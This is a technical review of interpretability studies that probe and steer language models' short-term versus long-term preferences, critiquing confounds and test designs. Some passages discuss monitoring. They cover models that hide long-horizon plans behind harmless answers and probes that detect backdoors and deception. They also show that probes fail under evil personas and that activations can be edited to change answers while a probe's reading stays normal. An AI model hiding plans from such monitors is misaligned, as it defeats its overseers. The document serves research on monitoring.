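| Crisis | Foundation | Urgency |
| Survive | Thrive | Urgency, since survival implies a threat |
| React | Anticipate | Reactive or preventive framing |
| Fix | Build | Reactive framing, since a repair needs a fault |
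| Execute | Design | Abstraction |
| Tactical | Strategic | Abstraction |
| Preserve | Transform | Risk, since change is less predictable |
| Consume | Invest | Risk, since an investment can fail |
| Harvest | Cultivate | Risk, since a crop can fail |
| Capture | Compound | Risk, since future gains may not arrive |

No single alternative explanation in the table easily accounts for 119 correct answers out of 120. Suppose a probe detected only urgency, and urgency separated the answers in the first four categories but not in the other six. The probe would score about 100% on the four and 50% on the six, or 70% overall. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can combine several clues, so it could use urgency in some categories and abstraction or risk in others. Abstraction is also more widespread than the table shows, because foundations and transformations are more abstract than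 most crises and acts of preservation.

The automatic checks on how specific and positive the two answers were should have limited differences in abstraction and mood, but no check covered urgency or risk.

Researchers could run a better check on the existing data by training a probe on the first four categories and testing it on the last four, where the short-term answers seldom describe an emergency. If the probe still scored well above 90%, urgency would be an unlikely explanation.

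### A direction for a way of speaking

Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that abstraction, urgency, strategic scope and proactive framing could dominate their direction. Steering would then shift "a broader short-term/long-term answer register", meaning a way of speaking suited to a situation such as an emergency or a strategy retreat, and not the time horizon alone. They regard the effect of steering on choices about money as a partial answer to this concern, but not as proof of what the direction means.

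Rios-Sialer and colleagues make a similar concession about their own steering vector, and leave its relation to risk, emotion and urgency for future work. The steered model's text is consistent with the vector representing a register. The model used phrases such as "future-ready" and "systemic redesign" when steered toward the long term, and phrases such as "remain calm" and "prioritize urgency" when steered toward the short term.

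The scoring method could not separate urgency from time horizon either. Claude rated each response from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term), using criteria that gave immediate triage as a short-term example and systemic redesign as a long-term one. A response that became more urgent but looked equally far ahead would probably have received a more short-term score.

### Why delay and abstraction go together

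More careful writing would remove some of these differences, but delay and abstraction may be hard to separate. According to construal-level theory in psychology, people think about the same event in abstract terms when it is distant and in concrete terms when it is near. For example, someone may think of moving house as a fresh start a year ahead, but as boxes and tape the day before.

In *The Future is Less Concrete than the Present*, Lee, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in brain activity. People value sooner rewards more highly, so comparing sooner and later rewards might have detected value instead of concreteness. To avoid this, they trained a decoder on scans of 24 people imagining 32 future events, eight for each combination of concrete or abstract and pleasant or unpleasant. Like a linear probe, the decoder computes a weighted sum, here of activity across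 the brain. On people left out of the training, its AUROC was 0.65 for concrete versus abstract events and 0.51, about chance, for pleasant versus unpleasant ones.

They then applied the decoder to scans of people considering delayed rewards. In one task, 39 people stated how much they would accept now instead of $75 in 14 to 364 days. The decoder's concreteness score fell as the delay grew, with an average correlation of −0.069. In the other task, 166 people chose between $20 today and a larger sum later, and the average correlation was −0.050.

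These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.069 means that delay accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the score. Noise probably hides part of the relationship, since the decoder was only moderately accurate even on events chosen to differ in concreteness.

The reward in the first task was always $75, so its description was equally concrete each time, but the brain activity still shifted slightly with the delay. If language models are similar, a model might represent "300 months" more abstractly than "3 months" even in otherwise identical sentences. Researchers can match the abstraction of two texts, but they can't directly match how abstractly a model represents them.

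*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives some reason to expect overlaps of this kind. It examines 28 contrasts in meaning, such as soft versus hard, in the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. These contrasts are correlated much as they are in human ratings, and the paper argues that this matters when trying to steer only one. If soft–hard lies close to kind–cruel, pushing a word toward "hard" should also push it toward "cruel".

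If a model likewise represents long-term plans as abstract, a probe that responds to both long time horizons and abstractness accurately reflects the model's representation. The probe would still be unreliable on plans that are long-term but concrete, such as planting an oak.

### Risk

A later reward is usually also a less certain one, because whoever promised it may go bankrupt or change their mind. Suppose that an agent doesn't mind waiting at all, but believes that an offer has a chance q of falling through on each day. The expected value of a reward r after t days is

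V = r · (1 − q)^t

This is the exponential formula with d = 1 − q. If q is 0.5%, d is 0.995, and the agent makes the same choices as an agent that is certain of payment but discounts by 0.5% a day.

Uncertainty about payment can also produce hyperbolic discounting. If an agent's beliefs about the rate at which offers fall through follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its average estimate of the chance of payment after a delay t is 1 / (1 + kt). When an agent chooses between sooner and later sums, we therefore cannot tell from these choices alone whether it is impatient or doubts that the later sum will be paid.

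Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), looked for risk in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. They obtained one steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on risk-related words and on safety-related words, and others by first measuring the model's own risk preferences. They then added these vectors to the residual stream while the model chose between gambles.

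In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen trained a linear probe on risk-averse and risk-seeking responses and found a single direction that ordered several models' choices between lotteries. Steering toward risk seeking lowered the models' implied discount rates, and steering toward risk aversion raised them. The same steering only weakly affected how selfishly the models divided money, so it did not change every economic choice equally.

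One would expect this if the models treat a delayed reward as a gamble. Leng and Nguyen note the opposite pattern in people, whose risk aversion tends to go with patience. The models' pattern also weakens the partial reply from money choices, because a direction for risk tolerance could make a model more willing to wait without changing how it values time.

Risk is a less convincing explanation for the probes' accuracy on text, because the long-term answer can be either riskier or safer. Investing is riskier than consuming, but redesigning a system to prevent failures reduces risk. A probe that labeled risky answers "long-term" would get the investing pair right and the redesign pair wrong. Neither Qwen3 study reports comparing its temporal direction with a risk direction, so the size of any overlap is unknown.

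### The comparison with reasoning errors

Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared temporal preference with one unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning. They created 1,250 math problems with two to four steps and inserted errors, such as a wrong operator or unit, into the first or second step of some. They trained one set of probes to detect whether a chain contained an error so far, and another to separate short-term from long-term answers. Both used activations compressed to 50 numbers.

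The error probes had these accuracies:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 31 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 82.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Accuracy is highest from layer 19 to layer 31, within the region that the paper associates with temporal preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore suggest that the region may serve a general "meta-cognitive" function, meaning that it tracks the model's own thinking. The accuracies at other layers don't support this very well. Accuracy is already close to 90% at layer 10 and is still 92% at layer 36, so the information is easy to read through most of the model.

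The two kinds of probe used different directions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the cosine between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.09 at the six layers they list. Two random directions in a 50-dimensional space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.14, so these values give no sign of a relationship, and the temporal probe is evidently not just detecting errors.

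However, the temporal probes could partly predict the errors. On the math problems, they were 73% accurate at layer 10 and 57% to 65% accurate at the listed layers from 19 to 25. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear overlap between the two representations.

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still produce similar outputs. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 1, and that the probes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). These weights are perpendicular, but the first entry accounts for most of the variance in both outputs. The outputs have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so their correlation is 0.8. A cosine near zero between two probes' weights therefore doesn't show that the probes use different information.

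Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the error probes mostly failed to predict the short-term and long-term labels, with an accuracy of exactly 50.0% at five of the six layers. A probe gets that accuracy if it gives every answer the same label, so the probes may have ranked the answers usefully even if the threshold, which was set on math problems, put them all on one side.

Ruling out arithmetic mistakes as an alternative explanation adds little, because few people would confuse them with long-term plans. The same comparison would be more informative with probes for urgency, abstraction and risk, each trained on texts that share a time horizon.

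### A crossed design

A more direct test would use texts in which horizon and its rivals do not go together. Lee and colleagues did this for concreteness and pleasantness by including all four combinations. For horizon and abstraction, the set would need long-term texts that are abstract or concrete, and short-term texts that are abstract or concrete. The most informative texts are those on which horizon and a rival predict different labels:

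| Text | Rival | Label based on horizon | Label based on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush the last seeds of a rare tree to the seed bank | Urgency | Long-term | Short-term |
| Stroll to the café for a coffee | Urgency | Short-term | Long-term |
| Plant oak saplings along the fence | Abstraction | Long-term | Short-term |
| Bring a spirit of openness to the phone call | Abstraction | Short-term | Long-term |
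| Regrow the forest that the fire destroyed | Framing | Long-term | Short-term |
| Put on oven gloves before lifting the tray | Framing | Short-term | Long-term |
| Buy a newborn a government bond for her retirement | Risk | Long-term | Short-term |
| Scratch a lottery card at the counter | Risk | Short-term | Long-term |

A probe that detects only horizon should do well on all of these texts, while one that detects only abstraction should do well where abstraction and horizon agree. The abstraction probe should mislabel nearly all the texts about oak saplings and phone calls, where the two disagree, so its accuracy would be about 50% if each combination had equally many texts.

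A probe can fail this test even if the model represents horizon perfectly. Suppose activations have two entries, one for horizon and one for abstraction, and the ordinary training answers are at (0, 0) for short-term and (2, 3) for long-term. The difference in means is (2, 3), and the threshold is 6.5, halfway between the two groups' scores. The probe labels the ordinary answers correctly. The oak saplings, which are long-term and concrete, are at (2, 0) and score 4, so the probe labels them "short-term". The phone call, which is short-term and abstract, is at (0, 3) and scores 9, so the probe labels it "long-term". Both errors occur because the training answers differed more in abstraction than in horizon.

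Training on all four combinations fixes this. The long-term mean is then (2, 1.5) and the short-term mean is (0, 1.5), so the direction is (2, 0) and abstraction has no effect on it. Testing the published probes on crossed texts would show what those probes detect, and training new probes on crossed texts would show whether the model contains information about horizon that is separate from abstraction.

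People would first need to rate each text as short-term or long-term. Some might consider rushing seeds to a seed bank a short-term task because the trip takes an hour, while others might consider it long-term because of the trees it saves. The researchers should drop texts on which the raters disagree.

Neither Qwen3 study reports a crossed test, and none appears to have been published for other models. The closest evidence comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who asked their model to classify goals as short-term or long-term. Of the 40 pairs it got wrong, they judged 25 to be ambiguous. In the other 15, the model called a clearly long-term goal short-term, and many of these goals were concrete tasks on a large scale, such as "fire glazed plates for the whole county". These errors are in the model's answers, not a probe's output, but reliance on abstraction would produce errors of this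 kind.

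## From a stated delay to a choice the probe can predict

To follow a deadline, a model has to turn a delay, which can be anything from a second to several centuries, into a binary choice between a sooner and a later reward. A probe might therefore fail to predict the choice even if it measured time horizon perfectly, without relying on urgency or abstraction.

### Horizons along a curve

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied this step in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 using 4,588 investment prompts. Each prompt offered two sums of money at two delays, with either no deadline or one of 16 deadlines ranging from one second to five centuries. They recorded activations at 15 layers and 16 places in the text, and plotted them along their principal components.

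Colouring the points by deadline showed ordered clusters along a curve, with seconds at one end and centuries at the other. The first component accounted for 44% to 71% of the variance at the reported places, compared with 2% to 5% in the implicit set. Much of that difference is probably because the prompts share a template and differ in little besides amounts, delays and deadlines.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then coloured the same points by the model's choice, at four of the fixed tokens that Qwen3's chat format adds after the user's text. At layer 31, the points for the two choices overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens, the end-of-turn marker, but separated cleanly by the fourth, the word "assistant". The points for prompts without a deadline were apart from the curve at the end-of-turn marker and had joined it by "assistant". The researchers conclude that attention reduces the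 horizon to a binary preference over these few tokens.

If they are right, it matters a lot which token a probe reads. Their own short-term/long-term probes read the token just before the end-of-turn marker, but in these plots the choice only appears after that token.

### What the plots can establish

If a straight line separates two groups in a two-dimensional plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space of 2,560 numbers. But groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space. The short-term and long-term answers of the implicit set overlapped in such a plot, and a probe still separated them. The overlap at the end-of-turn marker therefore doesn't show that the model has yet to choose.

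Training a probe for the choice at each of the four tokens and comparing the accuracies on new prompts would test the finding. A jump in accuracy between the end-of-turn marker and "assistant" would confirm it, while equal accuracies would mean that the choice was readable all along and only became more prominent. Finding a boundary that separates all 4,588 points in the full space would not be enough, because with this many dimensions one almost always exists, whatever the labels.

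The plots are harder to interpret because the two choices are already separate at layer 0, at the line break after "assistant". Since this token never varies, the difference must come from a single attention step, which is very unlikely to be enough to compare two investments against a deadline. That step could have copied information about an earlier word such as "centuries", which is correlated with choosing the later reward. In a patching experiment on one pair of prompts, activations before layer 19 had almost no effect on the answer, which also suggests that the early separation is not the decision.

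Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the direction for horizon is unstable within the prompt. Short deadlines lie on the negative side of the first component at the end of one section and on the positive side at the end of another. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. They fitted the components separately at each place and matched the signs only between neighbouring layers or positions, so a reversal between two plots may not reflect a real change. Training a probe at one place and testing it at the other would show whether the direction changes.

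They describe their plots as descriptive, and warn that a projection from 2,560 dimensions to two can distort the shape of the curve.

### One direction, several dimensions

A single direction can rank horizons even if their representations lie on a curve. Suppose activations have two entries, with a deadline of a day at (0, 0), a year at (1, 1) and a century at (2, 0). A probe with the weights (1, 0) scores them 0, 1 and 2, which is the right order. But it would also give a score of 1 to the point (1, 0), which is halfway along the straight line from a day to a century and doesn't correspond to any deadline. The probe's direction therefore recovers the order of the deadlines but not their whole representation. If the curve closed into a circle, as it might for the days of the week, no single direction could recover even the order.

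In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) measured how many dimensions a time-related quantity takes up. They gave models documents that switched between English and German at regular intervals and changed topic on a separate schedule. For each kind of change, a "timer" counts the sentences since that change last occurred. The models had no instructions to count.

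By lengthening the intervals, Zhang and Marin-Llobet raised the number of possible timer values from 3 to 51. They averaged the activations for each value and found the smallest number of dimensions that captured 90% of the variation between these averages. They also fitted a linear regression to predict the timer value on new documents. The table shows the results for four models together:

| Timer values | Dimensions needed | Rank correlation of linear prediction |
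|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 3.25 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 3.48 | 0.87 |
| 51 | 3.98 | 0.86 |

When the number of values rose from three to 51, the timers needed a little over twice as many dimensions. A single weighted sum still ranked the 51 values almost as well as it had ranked three. Delays may behave similarly, but the timers count only up to 50 sentences, a far narrower range than deadlines from a second to five centuries.

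The study also gives a reason not to infer a model's choices from a quantity that can be read from its activations. In a version with three timer values, Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted activations from the average for one value toward the average for another. A full shift made their decoder read the intended value in 94% of cases, compared with 7% for a random shift of the same size. But shifting the language timer from 1 to 2 did not consistently change the models' preference for continuing in English or German in a way specific to that timer. They tested the effect on output only for this shift and at one layer, so the timer may influence the output in some other way.

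### What a test of choice needs

To claim that a probe predicts intertemporal choices, a researcher needs a test with these features:

- The labels come from the model's own choices, not from the wording of the options.
- The probe reads activations from before the answer. Once the model has written "I choose: b)", a probe can simply detect the letter.
- Each pair of offers appears in both orders.
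- The test includes topics that are missing from the training data, such as medical treatment for a probe trained on investments.

Random sampling limits how accurate any such probe can be. If a model processes the same prompt twice, its activations at the prompt's last token are the same both times, even if it then gives different answers. If it chooses the later reward in 70% of runs, a probe that uses only those activations can be right at most 70% of the time on average. A better approach is to run the prompt many times and train the probe to predict how often the model chooses the later reward. To get different activations for the same two offers, the researcher has to vary something else, such as the role the model plays or the reasoning it has written so far.

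The probe also has to do better than a prediction from the prompt's wording. A short rule describes most of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's 960 answers about the two investments. The model chooses the sooner one when the deadline is six months or less, whichever comes first in the prompt when the deadline is one to five years, and the later one otherwise. Based on the published percentages, this rule predicts about 95% of the choices correctly, assuming that when the order changed the answer at one to five years, the model always chose the first option. A probe that was 95% accurate on these prompts would therefore do no better than a prediction from the deadline and the order of the options.

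### How a probe for "option a" passes for a probe for patience

If the sooner reward is always option a, "takes the later reward" and "answers b" are the same label, so a probe might detect only that the model is about to write "b". Swapping the options exposes this. If the model's choices depend only on the offers, such a probe will get every swapped prompt wrong, because the later reward is now option a.

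Swapping the order of the offers does not solve the problem alone when the model favours a position. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of prompts, and each pair presents the same two offers in both orders. In 80 pairs, the model takes whichever reward is listed first. In both prompts of each remaining pair, it takes the same reward, which is the later one in 10 pairs and the sooner one in the other 10.

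One probe detects only which reward comes first, and predicts that the model will take it. Another responds only to the offers. It correctly detects whether the model favours the later reward when order doesn't decide the matter, and it gives the same prediction in both orders. They would score as follows:

| Model's behaviour | Prompts | Order probe: correct | Patience probe: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
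| Takes the first option | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Takes the same reward in both orders | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |

Selecting the probe with the higher overall accuracy would mean keeping the order probe, which does not measure patience. On the 40 prompts with stable choices, the order probe is right 50% of the time and the patience probe 100%. Accuracy on such prompts should therefore be reported separately. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a two-year deadline would have no such figure, because the order of the options decided the answer in every pair and left no stable choices.

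A simple feature of the text can still explain stable choices. If the model waits whenever the later sum is very large, a probe that detects large sums will predict its choices whichever option comes first. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline that receives the amounts, delays and deadline would guard against this.

### Probes for the tasks a model prefers

Another way to keep position out of the activations is to record them when there is only one option in the prompt. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report posted online, uses this approach for preferences between tasks. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, read two tasks at a time and completed the one it chose. With about 15 comparisons for each of 10,000 tasks, the study fitted a score μ to every task, such that

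P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the model's choice. If A's score is higher by 1, the model chooses A about 84% of the time.

The probe then predicted each task's score from the activations on a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores, and they identified the chosen task in 77% of pairs. When the training data left out the topic of the test tasks, the correlation was still 0.82. A baseline that used a sentence embedding of the task reached only 0.35 on left-out topics, so the probe was using more information than a general summary of the text contains.

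In a later paper from the same project, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a stricter design. They randomised the order of the tasks and tested the probe on separate tasks from an independent round of choices. The correlations were 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on left-out topics for Gemma, and 0.94 and 0.87 for a larger Qwen model. The probes for both models also beat a text-embedding model larger than the one in the first study.

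These probes tracked some changes in preference without being retrained. In the first study, instructions such as "You hate cheese" changed both how often Gemma chose tasks about cheese and how highly the probe scored them. On the targeted tasks, the two changes correlated at 0.95. The probe might produce this result by detecting unfriendly words about cheese in the instructions, so the result is better evidence that the probe is flexible than that it detects a representation of value.

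Gilg and colleagues tested a case where wording was less likely to explain the probe's scores. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same subjects, and gave Gemma responses that carried out the tasks. When Gemma was in its default role, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on average. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil role, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on text embeddings of the same conversations also scored the harmful versions lower in the default role, but this difference did not reverse in the evil role.

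The success was only partial. The probe's predictions correlated at just 0.24 with the scores Gilg and colleagues measured for the evil role. In the first study, the correlation for a sadistic role was −0.16. A probe trained on a model's usual preferences may therefore be least reliable when those preferences have changed most, which is when someone monitoring the model would need it.

Researchers could apply the same method to money. They would have a model choose between many offers, each a sum with a delay, fit a score to every offer, and train a probe on prompts that contain one offer each. The probe would measure value rather than patience, because a larger sum raises an offer's score just as a shorter delay does. Researchers could measure patience by how slowly the score falls as the delay grows and the sum stays fixed. They could then tell the model to care more about the future and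 check whether the scores of delayed offers rise. Neither Qwen3 study reports such a probe.

### Behaviour in the text and behaviour still to come

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the closest published test of a probe for intertemporal choice. The study covers six behaviours in four models that reason before they answer, including Qwen3-14B. One of its datasets, Myopic Reward, consists of questions that offer a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

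To label activations by what the model went on to do, the researchers had it complete the rest of a response at least ten times from the end of each sentence. They labeled the activation at that sentence with the share of completions that ended in the behaviour, such as taking the immediate reward. These shares can depend on small differences in wording. With one harmful request, a model complied in 70% of completions if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to".

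Linear probes trained on 100 questions per dataset identified the more likely outcome on new questions with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. On Myopic Reward and the other two multiple-choice datasets, their predicted probabilities were off by about 20 to 30 percentage points on average.

The accuracies should be compared with a baseline, because the models did not choose the two rewards equally often. Qwen3-14B gave the myopic answer only 26% of the time, so always predicting the patient answer would be right about 74% of the time. The probes' errors in predicting probabilities are better evidence, because they were smaller than the errors from always predicting the dataset's average. Kortukov and colleagues do not say whether they showed each question with its options in both orders, so a preference for one position may also have helped the probes on Myopic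 Reward.

For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues trained a second set of probes only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. These probes were worse than the first set at predicting the outcome from the model's reasoning on all six datasets. The gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer. They conclude that models represent upcoming behaviour differently from behaviour they have already shown.

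That conclusion may be too strong. A shift in scores like the one that may have lowered the 32B probes' accuracy on implicit answers could also occur between final answers and reasoning. Such a shift would worsen both of the study's measures even if the probes' ranking stayed good, so comparing AUROCs would be informative.

In either case, a probe can be accurate on finished answers and still be poor at predicting what the model will choose. This warning applies even more to both Qwen3 studies, which trained their probes on finished answers that the model had not chosen itself.

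The forecasts in the newer study were good enough to steer the model's answers. Kortukov and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write ten candidates for each sentence, and kept the one that a probe rated most or least likely to lead to the myopic answer. The share of myopic answers rose from 26% to 77% when they kept the most likely candidate, and fell to 4% when they kept the least likely. The probes used here were small neural networks, which predicted slightly better than the linear probes. A classifier that read only the candidate sentences and selected those in favour of waiting might have done much the same.

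### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

A probe can make its prediction even earlier. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes at the last token before a model begins its written reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the probe direction also changed more than half of the answers, so Cox and colleagues argue that models often settle on an answer before reasoning.

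This can't be true of every prompt. In the study by Kortukov and colleagues, between 23% and 88% of the prompts in a dataset, depending on the model, led to different outcomes in different runs. On those prompts, the final outcome depends partly on what the model happens to write, so a probe that reads the activations before the model starts writing can at best estimate the probability of each outcome.

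Probing the activations both before and during the reasoning could help show whether the reasoning influences a model's choice between a sooner and a later reward. If a probe predicted the choice equally well at both points, the reasoning would probably have little influence on the choice. If the probe became more accurate only after the model had compared the two delays, the comparison might influence the choice, but the probe could also be detecting a conclusion the model had just written.

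### Horizons that a model does not state

The volunteer project linked to Shenk is more ambitious. *What is temporal awareness?* distinguishes a model's stated horizon, such as when it recommends the long-term plan, from an internal horizon implied by its activations. The volunteers worry that a model could give a harmless short-term answer while planning far ahead, and they hope a probe would reveal the mismatch.

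The project describes the internal horizon as the point at which the model stops caring about the future. With hyperbolic discounting there is no such point, because 1 / (1 + kt) never reaches zero. A researcher could instead choose a cutoff, such as the delay at which a reward keeps only a tenth of its value:

t = 9 / k

At k = 0.013 per day this is 692 days, and at k = 0.0025 it is 3,600 days, or almost ten years. A probe that labels text "short-term" or "long-term" measures neither k nor t, so its output can't be compared directly with this kind of horizon.

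A mismatch between a probe and a model's words can also arise without any hidden plan. The probe may be wrong, and if hidden plans are rare, errors could account for most of the mismatches. The probe may also respond to text other than the recommendation. For instance, when a model advises a user against a 30-year mortgage, the probe may respond to the mention of 30 years rather than to the advice.

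To show that a probe detects a hidden horizon, researchers would need a model whose actual horizon they know from another source. They could train one copy of a model to work toward a payoff many steps away while describing its plans as short-term, and a second copy to pursue only the next step. After confirming that the two copies act differently, they would give both the same short-term text and compare the probe's scores. The wording could not explain a difference in scores, but the training might have changed the activations in ways unrelated to horizon, so the researchers would also need copies trained on some other hidden aim.

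The project's introduction cites probes that have detected hidden backdoors and a 70-billion-parameter model's strategic deception, with detection scores of up to 0.999. Such scores require examples that researchers already know to be deceptive or honest. The introduction cites no comparable case for time horizon, and none appears to have been published.

An easier first test could use the examples in which Qwen3-4B wrote that it preferred the money today and then answered "later". Researchers could train a probe on other questions to predict the final answer, then apply it just before the last word in these examples. If the probe predicted "later", it would be detecting something that the written reasoning had not stated. However, it would still be predicting only the next word, and the project's goal is to detect plans that extend over many steps.

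## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

A probe could predict a model's choices from a direction that has no effect on them, as long as the direction correlates with something that does. To test whether the model uses the direction itself, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change.

### A probe direction that the model can do without

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, trained a probe that reads dates almost perfectly from directions the model does not seem to need. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions such as how many days there are between March 15 and June 22. The probe predicted the day of the year from activations at layer 1. It predicted the day as a position on a circle, because December 31 is next to January 1, using one weighted sum for the sine and another for the cosine. Its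 predictions accounted for 98% of the variation.

They then removed the probe's two directions from the activations. For a single direction u of length 1, removal means

h ← h − (u · h) u

Removing the direction u from an activation h subtracts the part of h that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the dot product is 11, so the result is (5, 10) − (6.6, 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Its dot product with u is 0. After removal, a probe that uses only u gives every activation the same score.

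The removal lowered the model's accuracy on the duration questions by only 0.6 percentage points, from 42%. Fadnavis and colleagues also searched the same layer for the four directions whose removal would lower accuracy the most, starting from arbitrary directions and adjusting them over 400 steps to make the correct answer less likely. Removing these four directions and all their combinations reduced accuracy to 0%. Removing four random directions lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

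A probe can be accurate even when it finds a direction the model does not use. Suppose two entries of an activation encode the date, but later layers use only the second. A probe could predict every date correctly from the first entry, but setting that entry to zero would not change the model's answers.

The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. In single-digit addition, removing the probe's directions did not lower accuracy, while removing the searched subspace lowered it by 68 points. In a task about distances along a number line, removing the probe's directions raised accuracy by 6 points, and removing the searched subspace lowered it by 20. Fadnavis and colleagues also probed Pythia 1.4B, a model with saved copies from throughout its training. In the copy saved before training, a date probe already accounted for about 96% of the variation, although the network could not yet have learned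 to calculate with dates.

It is less clear that Gemma computes durations in the searched subspace. The paper calls its method Distributed Alignment Search, but the usual version, described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a stricter goal. It replaces the part of an activation in the subspace with the same part from another prompt, and looks for a subspace where this swap produces the right new answer. For example, if the other prompt has April 15 in place of March 15, the model should now answer 68 days instead of 99. A subspace that passes this test carries the date in a form the model can use, whereas one that only breaks the answers when removed might carry something else the model needs to answer the question.

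This seems to have happened here. In one of the comparisons, none of the model's answers began with a whole number after the removal, so the model was not just miscounting days. The damage was still fairly specific. The model kept its perfect scores on 80 addition and 80 counting questions, but lost 10 points on a set of subtraction questions.

These doubts about the searched subspace do not affect the finding that removing the probe's directions was harmless. However, the researchers seem to have edited the activation at only one token, so attention in later layers could have retrieved the dates again from earlier tokens. The finding therefore shows that the model can do without the directions at that point, but the model may still use the same information elsewhere.

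### The angle between reading and use

Fadnavis and colleagues express the gap between the probe and the searched subspace as an angle. For two single directions, this is the ordinary angle between them. For two subspaces with k dimensions each, one finds the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. One then finds the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on until there are k angles. The readout–mediator angle is their average:

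θ = (1/k) · Σ arccos σᵢ

The σᵢ are the cosines of the k angles. An average of 0° means the subspaces are identical, and 90° means they are perpendicular.

The measured angle was about 88°, which sounds like strong evidence that the two are unrelated. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular. For random subspaces in a space with d dimensions, the average angle is approximately

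arccos √(k/d)

Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, so a random direction would be about 88.3° from the subspace found by the search for k = 2 and 87.6° for k = 4. The probe's direction was about as far away. Smaller angles were possible, since five searches from different starting points found subspaces only 12° to 34° apart.

The angle alone doesn't show whether removing a subspace will change the answers. Fadnavis and colleagues also removed the four directions in which the activations varied most, with this result:

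| Subspace removed | Average angle to the searched subspace | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 points |
| Random | 87.6° (expected) | 0.04 points |
| Four main principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 points |
| Searched subspace | 0° | 42 points |

The principal components were at almost as large an angle to the searched subspace as random directions, yet removing them cut the model's accuracy by nearly half. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that the angle limits the damage from removal, but the proof assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't. In directions where activations vary a lot, even a slight overlap can matter, much as two probes with perpendicular weights can produce similar outputs. The removal test is therefore better evidence of whether the model uses a direction than the angle is.

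The angle does matter for monitoring. In another experiment, Fadnavis and colleagues edited activations along both sets of directions at once, shifting the searched subspace by the equivalent of 71 days while keeping the probe's reading within 6 days of the true date. This shows that a probe's reading can stay normal while activations change in ways that matter to the answer. The edit is not a practical attack, because most people who use a model cannot edit its activations.

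### Patching the 4B model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of the 4B model that affect intertemporal choices. They used 71 pairs of investment prompts and patched activations between the two prompts in each pair, which differ in their temporal framing, such as the deadline. One prompt is called clean and the other corrupted, although neither contains an error.

The measure is based on y, the difference between the scores the model gives to its two possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. When the researchers copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, they calculate

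recovery = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

If y is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching raises the corrupted value to 1, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%. They also patched corrupted activations into the clean run and calculated the disruption, the share of the difference that this removes.

Attention at layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs at layers 35 and 31 had clearly larger effects than the other components. Layer 24 was the only attention layer with a disruption above 50%. A method that takes less compute, using gradients to estimate the effects of patching, also pointed to layer 24 and to layers 31 to 35 on a different set of questions. Attention at layer 24 also mattered when the model classified goals as short-term or long-term, so its role isn't specific to choices about money.

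In a repeat on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, attention had its largest effect 60% to 70% of the way through each model. The most effective single attention layer recovered 86% to 92% of the difference in the smallest models and 18% to 30% in those with 4 billion parameters or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues infer that the computation is more spread out in larger models. They also warn that y hardly differed between the clean and corrupted prompts in the smallest models. If the difference is only 0.1, a meaningless change of 0.09 counts as a 90% recovery.

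Patching shows that these components affect the choice, but not that the model uses the probe direction. The researchers replaced a component's whole output, which may contain the deadline, the preferred investment and the letter of the answer. The MLP at layer 35 is the last in the model, so its effect may well come from determining which letter the model writes.

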